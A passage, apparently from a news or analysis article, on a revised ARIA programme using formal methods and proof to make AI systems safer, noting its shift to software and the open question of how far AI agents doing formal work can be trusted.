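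The new plan also does not provide the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds requested. It describes no AI system that controls a power grid or other physical process under the kind of guarantee ARIA first proposed. Its focus on software is consistent with the critics' view that formal methods work best where people can describe a system exactly, and with Ammann's view that such uses are valuable in themselves. The programme assumes that AI agents can do much of the formal work without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they can contribute still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. Ammann lists this as an open question, one that proof was partly meant to avoid.
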